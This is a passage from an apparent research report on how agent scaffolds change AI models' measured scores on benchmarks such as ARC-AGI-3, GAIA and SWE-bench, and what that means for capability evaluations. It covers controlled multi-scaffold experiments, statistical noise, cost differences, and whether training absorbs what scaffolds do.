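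### ARC-AGI-3 and the GPT-6 models

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games. An agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's standard scaffold is deliberately simple and treats every developer's models alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the scaffold made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. After each action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with summaries, as it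 already did in ChatGPT and Codex. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so extra spending can't explain the gain, unlike in Poetiq's case. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra reached 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

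TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) says that this score also came from the provider adapter. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

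In August 2026, NVIDIA's agent AVO scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels with Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. NVIDIA warns against attributing the 70-point difference to AVO, since the reasoning settings and much else about the two tests differed. ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 at only one reasoning level because time was short. VISTA, an earlier scaffold, had completed the same levels with Opus 5 using about 14% more actions than AVO, and Strands Agents later reported 99.95% with its own open-source software.

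Not all of these scaffolds predated their models:

- **The provider adapter** was new when GPT-6 Astra came out. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces the announcement in which ARC Prize calls it that. Its two main features were older, and every Codex user had them from the first day.
- **AVO** began as an agent for speeding up code that runs on graphics chips. NVIDIA added the connection to the games later and took parts of its design from VISTA, whose developers had already tested Opus 5. The general agent was therefore older than the complete system that scored 100%.
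- **A coding-agent scaffold** from May 2026 clearly came before both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the agent writes a small program that simulates each game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.5, it scored 58.1% on the public games.

The last result complicates the comparison between models because a richer scaffold had already raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.5, by almost 58 points, from 0.4% in the standard scaffold.

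| Model | Standard scaffold | Richer scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 58.1% (simulation programs, public games) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (OpenAI's two settings, public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% (AVO, public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (provider adapter) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% (provider adapter) |

Whether the overhang grew depends on which older result is the baseline. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, while similar features added 37 for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests growth. But from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, scores on the standard scaffold rose 62 points, while the best scores in the table rose about 42. By that comparison, users saw a smaller jump than testers did. Both comparisons are inexact because GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's unpublished games, while the older models' richer-scaffold scores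 come from the public ones. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, users saw almost no jump because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the top of the scale.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% in the standard scaffold. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points remain when both models use the standard scaffold, and the other 37 come from moving GPT-6 Astra to the adapter.

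### How far the cases support the four premises

The cases bear on the four premises of the thesis as follows:

| Case | Existed before the model | Worked at once | Outperformed the evaluation scaffold | Evaluators did not allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes, within eight days | Unknown, as the tasks differed | Unclear |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes, though at a higher cost than the plain model | Not a safety test |
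| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | Probably, but the version is unknown | Yes, soon after release | Yes, by far less on the revised tasks | At first, but not a safety test |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | The main features did | Yes | Yes, at a lower cost | No, as ARC Prize reported both scores |

The first two premises are strongly supported. XBOW and Poetiq already had working scaffolds, and both switched to the new models quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, the makers of the coding agent Devin similarly said they were integrating the model into their existing scaffold on launch day.

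ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for the third premise, because the same model played the same games for less money. However, its standard scaffold did not give the model memory that OpenAI's products already provided, so a safety tester using Codex or a similar tool would have avoided the problem. The case of GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench is similar, because two other scaffolds avoided most of the loss. These cases show how much capability a weak or badly matched evaluation scaffold can hide, but they provide little evidence about how much a prebuilt scaffold would outperform a good evaluation scaffold.

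Only XBOW's case bears directly on the fourth premise, because no other case involves a dangerous capability and a developer's safety evaluation. It is also the only case without a common set of tasks. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that its results were probably lower bounds, but readers can't tell from that warning how much higher the true figure might be.

The cases are not a representative sample. XBOW, Poetiq, NVIDIA and Strands Agents all build scaffolds and benefit from showing that their scaffolds matter. A firm that swapped in a new model and saw little change would have less reason to publish. The cases show that large effects can occur at or soon after release, but not how often they do.

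## Controlled tests of one model in several scaffolds

In several of those cases, the companies chose which results to publish. Selective reporting is less of a problem in a controlled experiment because the researcher fixes the models and tasks, changes only the scaffold, and reports every result. The experiment measures C(M, P, b) − C(M, E, b), the gain from moving one model from scaffold E to scaffold P. About a dozen such experiments appeared in 2026. Some detected no gain from changing scaffolds, while one reported a gap of 44 points.

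### Experiments with large gaps

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is just the basic agent loop. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out in a fresh context. On the 86 harder questions, the gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold were:

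| Model | All failed runs counted as wrong | Runs hit by a software fault left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The columns differ because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own client software couldn't read, which ended the run. This happened mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner, where about a fifth of Opus 4.7's runs on the harder questions never finished. Counting those runs as wrong lowers a scaffold's score for a fault in Anthropic's software, but excluding them may inflate the score if they were on harder questions. The headline result for Opus 4.7, 84% in its best scaffold and 56% in ReAct, excludes them.

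ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Opus 4.7 beat its ReAct score by almost the same amount in both of the other scaffolds, which shared a set of tools, so the tools may explain much of its gap. They can't explain every difference between scaffolds, because Gemini scored 86% in the scaffold that plans first and 75% in the one with a rater, using the same tools. Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering, but turned reasoning off to control costs. A written plan may help a model more when it can't reason privately. If so, the gaps would be smaller in normal use.

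Some of the largest gaps come from small coding models. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three open-weight models in six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover, a gap of 44 points. The other two models had gaps of 37 and 28 points.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose scaffolds with three models on 350 coding tasks, and averaged three runs of each pairing. The best and worst scaffolds were 24.3 points apart with Qwen 3.6-flash, and 10.2 points apart with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes Agent came first with all three models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat DeepSeek's own scaffold by about 5 points.

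Large gaps are less common in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once each, on 274 workplace tasks and gave partial credit for incomplete work. The best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart for nine of the models and 39.2 points apart for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

*EverydayBench* (2026) uses 77 live everyday tasks, such as looking things up, comparing options and making plans. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32% of them in Codex, 22% in Goose, 21% in Pi and 13% in Qwen Code.

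Gundlach and colleagues compared the effects of scaffolds and models using existing data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models. They first used a regression to predict scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's. However, most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark and may be too closely fitted to it. The comparisons also depend on the baseline, the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. A weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better.

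In other data, the model matters more than the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a regression across many benchmarks in which the difference between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in coding results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. Such shares depend heavily on what is in the data, because including one very weak model or very poor scaffold raises the share attributed to that factor.

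### Experiments with small gaps

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. METR normally uses its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has the model propose several possible actions at each step, rate them, and carry out the best one. In February 2026, METR tested whether the developers' heavily engineered products would do better than these scaffolds.

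METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each native scaffold with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed stronger for that model. To gauge the uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. These shares give no sign of an advantage for the native scaffolds, but they don't show how large an advantage the comparison could have missed.

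Developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check in on the work, which may have hurt the tools' performance in fully automated tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, though no user was present. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve the results.

Arjmandi's comparison of native scaffolds with a neutral one also showed almost no average difference. With Opus 4.8, the native scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and with GPT-5.5 it scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9). The 80 tasks were not a random sample, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two native systems had disagreed in an earlier screening.

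*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of them in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that scaffolds have small effects, because it also measures how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and four attempted the other 447. On the hard tasks, rerunning an identical setup changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

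No scaffold led consistently. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% margin of about one point either way. In eight of twelve comparisons on individual models, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 2 points of one another on 400 spreadsheet tasks.

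There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

Other coding studies also found that changing the scaffold had little effect on accuracy. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a scaffold with only a command line was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks. In *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, Dickson (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which switching among Claude Code, Codex and Pi changed pass rates by only a few points across seven models.

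### Gaps that chance would produce

Liu and Han's reruns let us estimate the gap in scores we would see if every scaffold were equally good. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). If runs disagree 13% of the time, then p(1 − p), the variance of one result, averages 0.065. A score based on n results then has a standard deviation of √(0.065/n), or 3.6 percentage points for 50 tasks. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 1.7 standard deviations for three scaffolds, 2.1 for four, 2.5 for six and 2.7 for seven.

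| Study | Scaffolds | Results per score | Gap expected from chance | Reported gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 50 | 6 points | 2 and 8 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 | 274 | 4 points | 5 to 39 points |
| *EverydayBench* | 4 | 77 | 6 points | 19 points |
| Starace, harder questions | 3 | 258 | 3 points | 6 to 20 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 | 100 | 6 points | 28 to 44 points |
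| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 1,050 | 2 points | 10 to 24 points |

Chance alone could produce both of Vats and Golev's gaps and much of the smaller gaps in Yao and colleagues' data, although the formula fits those data less closely because of partial credit. Chance can't produce the large gaps. Other models and tasks may vary more from run to run than Liu and Han's did, but even doubling the rate of disagreement would raise the expected gaps by only about 40%. The formula's prediction of 3.5 points also agrees reasonably well with an experiment that Liu and Han cite, in which ten identical runs of 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

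Results from a single run can be misleading even with hundreds of tasks. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. The difference was statistically significant in that run alone, but not when they combined the runs.

### Weak and badly matched scaffolds

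A faulty connection between the scaffold and the test can change a score more than any difference in scaffold design. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw scaffold in two ways. When the model had to write out its patch as text, it solved 19.3% of the tasks, because 69% of the patches wouldn't apply to the code. When it edited the files directly and the test software collected the changes, it solved 71.2%. METR had a milder version of this problem when its scoring software rejected correct answers from the native scaffolds because of stray spaces and line breaks. METR found the fault by reading the logs and corrected the scores.

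Even with sound connections, one or two scaffolds account for much of the spread in several studies. Leaving out the lowest scores always narrows a gap, but the amount varies greatly:

| Model | Scaffolds left out | Original gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | GenericAgent and Meta-Harness | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | GenericAgent and Meta-Harness | 24.3 points | 10.3 points |
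| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GenericAgent and Meta-Harness | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | AutoCodeRover and Agentless | 44 points | 41 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | AutoCodeRover and Agentless | 28 points | 9 points |
| Devstral Small | AutoCodeRover and Agentless | 37 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Goose and Nanobot | 6.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Kimi-K3 | Goose and Nanobot | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |
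| Qwen3.8-27B | Goose and Nanobot | 39.2 points | 6.8 points |

The first three rows use data from Zheng and colleagues, the middle rows use data from Zhao and colleagues, and the last three use data from Yao and colleagues. Meta-Harness is an automatically modified version of GenericAgent, so the two share a design. Zhao and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover and Agentless without their usual steps for testing a patch.

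Goose was the best of the seven scaffolds for GPT-5.6 Terra, so it isn't weak in general. Yao and colleagues used the logs to trace its trouble with Qwen3.8-27B to a mismatch between the model and the scaffold. The model kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, whereas other models read the same files from the command line. In some runs, Qwen3.8-27B eventually reached the information it needed but never produced the required files.

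Mismatches between model and scaffold also explain much of the rest of Zhao and colleagues' results. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, where 95% of its failures were runs that looped or hit a limit, compared with 32% in OpenHands. Devstral Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers had helped to develop the model.

For coding, the choice among sound scaffolds usually changes a capable model's score by a few points, and occasionally by around ten. A model scores tens of points lower when the scaffold works badly with it or is incorrectly connected to the test. Testers can often catch these problems by reading the logs of failed runs or trying a second scaffold.

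### Differences between models, tasks and limits

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that the scaffold with a rater helped all three Claude models once faulty runs were excluded, but had no clear benefit for GPT-5.5 or Gemini. The benefit varied by developer rather than by the model's overall strength. Training on a particular scaffold can also make a model's results depend more on which scaffold it runs in. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less.

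When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Starace also turned reasoning off, which could have changed both the scores and the gaps between scaffolds.

The ranking of scaffolds can reverse with the type of task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex was 10 points ahead of Goose on *EverydayBench* but one point behind it on Yao and colleagues' workplace tasks. The everyday tasks were live, whereas the workplace tasks ran in closed environments, so differences in web tools may partly explain the reversal. If so, coding tests that block internet access would not measure an important difference between scaffolds.

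Arjmandi's near-zero average difference between scaffolds for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. The native scaffold was 9 points behind on 61 tasks from real software projects and 24 points ahead on 19 programming contest problems. A difference this large between task types would rarely arise by chance, but Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both scaffolds, so those problems could not be used to compare the scaffolds for that model.

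Scaffolds don't necessarily differ much on long tasks. METR's tasks include long ones, and Liu and Han's hardest would take a person from one hour to more than four, yet neither study found one scaffold that was consistently best. In the earlier worked example, the scaffold's advantage on long tasks came from a checker that the other setup lacked. Modern coding agents can run a project's tests from the command line, so even a simple scaffold lets the model check its own work.

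Unequal limits on output length also create gaps between scaffolds. When a model's reply reaches its maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though chance could explain an increase of that size.

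In Arjmandi's experiment, the neutral scaffold reached the 20-minute time limit in 32 of 160 runs with Opus 4.8, while the native scaffold did so once. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 runs passed. With more time, some of the other 21 might have passed too, which would have widened the neutral scaffold's narrow lead.

A shortage of budget doesn't explain every result. METR repeated its Claude Code test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Models scored lower in ReAct even though they did more work in it. On the harder GAIA questions, they averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds, and they also wrote more text.

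### The same score at a lower cost

Scaffolds that achieve similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in accuracy. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60% on Terminal-Bench 4 in the Pi scaffold at $4.66 a task, and 52% in another scaffold at $19.94. At those rates, $1,000 would pay for about 129 solved tasks in Pi and 26 in the other scaffold.

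A scaffold's cost affects who can use a capability. Two scaffolds may perform equally well with a large inference budget, while only the cheaper one completes the task on a small budget. Tests at the larger budget would show no scaffold overhang, although one exists for users with less money. A cheaper scaffold also lets the same user attempt more targets or try again after a failure. Retrying is especially useful when success is easy to recognise, as it is for someone trying to break into a computer system.

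In the most extreme cases on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a specialist scaffold matched the general-purpose one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so switching scaffolds in these cases cuts the price as much as roughly two years of progress would. A group that couldn't afford to use a capability with the testers' scaffold might be able to afford it on release day with a different one.

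Some reported differences in token use are probably too large. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures imply that Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus. That is implausibly low for an agent that sends its history back to the model on every turn, so Goose may have left some tokens out of its count. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds count tokens differently. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OpenCode used only about 1.3 times as many tokens per task as Goose.

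The cheapest scaffold also changes with the model. Mini-SWE-agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and used more tokens overall in mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three scaffolds cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. A cost advantage measured with an old model may therefore disappear with its successor.

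### Comparisons across a release

Few of these experiments include both an old model and its successor, so most can't compare the measured jump with the deployed jump. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't show how scaffolds have changed over time. Most of the experiments also use scaffold versions that were current at the time of testing, which the scaffolds' builders may already have adapted to the newer models.

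Liu and Han's data include one suitable pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These are the numbers of hard tasks each model solved out of 45, averaged where there were two runs:

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +1.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −1.5 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +8 |

Testers who used mini-SWE-agent would have measured a 3-point drop from the older model to the new one, while users with the best scaffold for each model would have seen an 11-point gain, from 22 tasks to 27. This resembles the original CORE-Bench result for Opus 4.5. However, it is the most striking result among seven models and comes from only 45 tasks, and the new model scored almost the same with its different scaffolds on the larger set. Liu and Han didn't run the older model on that set, so a more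 reliable calculation isn't possible.

The experiments also provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, because most of the tasks involve ordinary programming, research and office work. Six of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks were security problems, and the three scaffolds solved between 8% and 17% of them, too few to compare the scaffolds.

In a smaller test, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, which predates the model. It solved the same number of tasks as in the current version, give or take one. The old scaffold worked with the new model, as the thesis requires, but another year of development added almost nothing to the score.

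## Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

One explanation for that result is that newer models do much of what scaffolds used to do. If so, the gain from a better scaffold should fall with each generation. The scaffold overhang would shrink, and users would see a smaller jump between models than testers measure. But developers also train models for particular scaffolds and teach them to use tools that older models handled badly, which can make the choice of scaffold matter more.

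### How training absorbs a scaffold

Developers train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent, and may include reinforcement learning inside an agent loop. For this step, the developer puts the model in a scaffold with a command line, gives it a task such as fixing a bug, and lets it work until it stops. A grading program then runs the project's tests. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in runs that passed, and less likely to repeat what it did in runs that failed.

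Models can learn to plan and check their work without a separate reward for either. A model that happens to run the tests before it finishes will catch some of its own mistakes, so those runs pass more often and training reinforces the habit. Guo and colleagues call this "internalization" and say that planning, tool use, verification and recovery from errors are all moving into models this way.

In the earlier worked example, an external checker that caught 80% of failures and allowed one retry raised the new model's success on a 100-step task from 5% to 51%. If training taught the model to catch and retry the same failures itself, it would succeed 51% of the time without the checker, and adding the checker wouldn't help because it can't detect the failures that remain. Users with the checker would still get 51%, but testers without it would now measure 51% instead of 5%, so the overhang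 would be gone.

The overhang disappears only if the model and the checker catch the same failures. If the checker also caught 80% of the failures the model missed, success would rise from 51% to 87%. A checker might do this by using information the model lacks, such as the results of private tests.

The same training can make a model dependent on one scaffold's tools and editing format, which other scaffolds may not offer. Testers sometimes have to adjust for this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the organisation's own runs of the benchmark, records a March 2026 change to avoid overriding Codex's native tools when testing OpenAI's newer models.

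Stronger models can also benefit from tools that weaker ones can't use well. For example, a larger budget for summarising its history helped Opus 4.5 with web research but didn't help Sonnet 4.5. Training also can't replace some of a scaffold's jobs, such as giving the model access to a database or somewhere to keep files between sessions. Guo and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep dividing the work between model and scaffold.

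### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

In 2024, METR published an experiment comparing the gains from post-training and scaffolding on 195 fairly easy tasks, including web research, programming puzzles and server repairs. In a basic scaffold that could only run shell commands and Python code, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, even with a demonstration in its prompt. The post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. Using unrounded scores, METR put the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

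METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest. Success rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

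This is some evidence that good post-training leaves less for a scaffold to add. But the 26 points include the gain from turning a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Two successive released models would both already have that gain, so it can't explain a jump between them. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, which may exaggerate the gain from post-training. It left many obvious techniques untried and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, so the 8 points may understate what others could have achieved.

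Scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to show that scaffolds came to matter less over the next two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a difference of 29 points. A commenter on the forum LessWrong reported that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold, a difference of 7 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with only a command line, according to a chart Willison reproduced.

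A ceiling effect accounts for part of the narrowing, since Opus 4.5 already scores 76.8% and can't gain 29 points. On the logit scale, which gives a fairer comparison, a gain as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would take Opus 4.5 to about 92%. The ceiling would therefore cut the gain by about half, to 15 points. It explains little of the narrowing for Opus 4, whose gain was 24% as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in points and 28% as large on the logit scale.

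The weak starting scaffold probably explains more. Anthropic got 49% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with just a command line and a text editor, and the best public scaffold added only 13 points to that. Opus 4's gain is 63% as large as that 13-point gain on the logit scale. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the 33% and the 49% may not come from the same one. The effect of scaffolds may have shrunk, but by much less than the drop from 29 points to 7 suggests.

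The test's real ceiling is also unclear. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) scores Claude Opus 5 at 97% in mini-SWE-agent, so most of the tasks that Opus 4.5 failed were possible to pass. But OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* warns that scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. A model that has memorised a fix needs little help from a scaffold, so memorisation could narrow the spread on this test without making scaffolds any less useful on new tasks.

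SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, leaves more room for improvement. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, compared with Anthropic's 51.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above Anthropic's 53.4%. The two organisations' test conditions may have differed in other ways, but almost half the tasks were unsolved, so Anthropic's results weren't clearly better even though the scores were well below the maximum.

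### Elaborate scaffolds for machine-learning work

The clearest evidence that training absorbs scaffolds comes from agents that build machine-learning models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) used 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which checks whether an agent would have won a medal in past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Scaffolds for this work have grown elaborate. Some search a tree of candidate solutions, and others coordinate teams of agents.

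The researchers compared four such scaffolds with Malena, their own much simpler agent. Malena is one long coding session in OpenCode, with a few extra tools for submitting results and managing background jobs. Whenever the model stops, a short prompt tells it to continue. Every agent had 24 hours and the same hardware. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, while the best of the four scaffolds won them in 47.1%. None of the four had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any model tested.

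Brilliantov and colleagues also added common components one at a time. Four ways of choosing which earlier solution to improve differed by at most 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, which could be due to chance. Running three agents in parallel and letting them message one another reduced the medal rate on 14 tasks from 56% to 33%. In the logs, the model built one working pipeline, then tried variations on it while reusing its own code and saved results. Extra structure may have helped so little because the model was already doing the kind of search that the elaborate scaffolds impose.

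Weaker models may still need the help. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the tree-searching scaffold MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, although the margins of error overlap.

By far the largest gain came from the most basic part of the scaffold, which lets the model read files, run code and fix errors as it works. Without it, the model had to write a complete program as text, and if the program failed, it saw only the error message. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from this access than their preview versions did, which suggests that better training in tool use makes tools more valuable. The overhang may therefore grow for testers who give a model no way to run code and shrink for those who provide a plain coding session.

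The study tested only open-weight models, and its competitions are public, so solutions may have appeared in the models' training data. The researchers may also have tuned Malena more carefully than its rivals, although they fixed bugs in the rivals and tried several configurations. With GLM 5.2, Malena's model use cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for the scaffold AiScientist, because Malena kept resending one long history. Hardware cost more than model use for both scaffolds.

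Costs can differ in ordinary coding too. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, found that the choice among popular scaffolds had little effect on how many tasks an agent solved. But the combination of scaffold and model could double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

### Do stronger models depend less on their scaffold?

If training teaches models to do what scaffolds do for them, stronger models should have smaller gaps between their scores with the best and worst scaffolds. Starace registered that prediction before running the GAIA experiment and reports that it failed. With faulty runs excluded, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, had a larger gap on the harder questions than Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5.

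The data don't show a clear trend in the opposite direction either. The gap on those questions averaged 17 points for the three flagship models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) and 24 for the two smaller Claude models. If faulty runs count as wrong, the averages are 12 and 15. On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Haiku and between 4 and 13 for the flagships. Starace's prediction failed within the Claude family on hard questions, where ReAct's different tools may have affected the results, but the average gap was still smaller for the flagships, as Starace expected.

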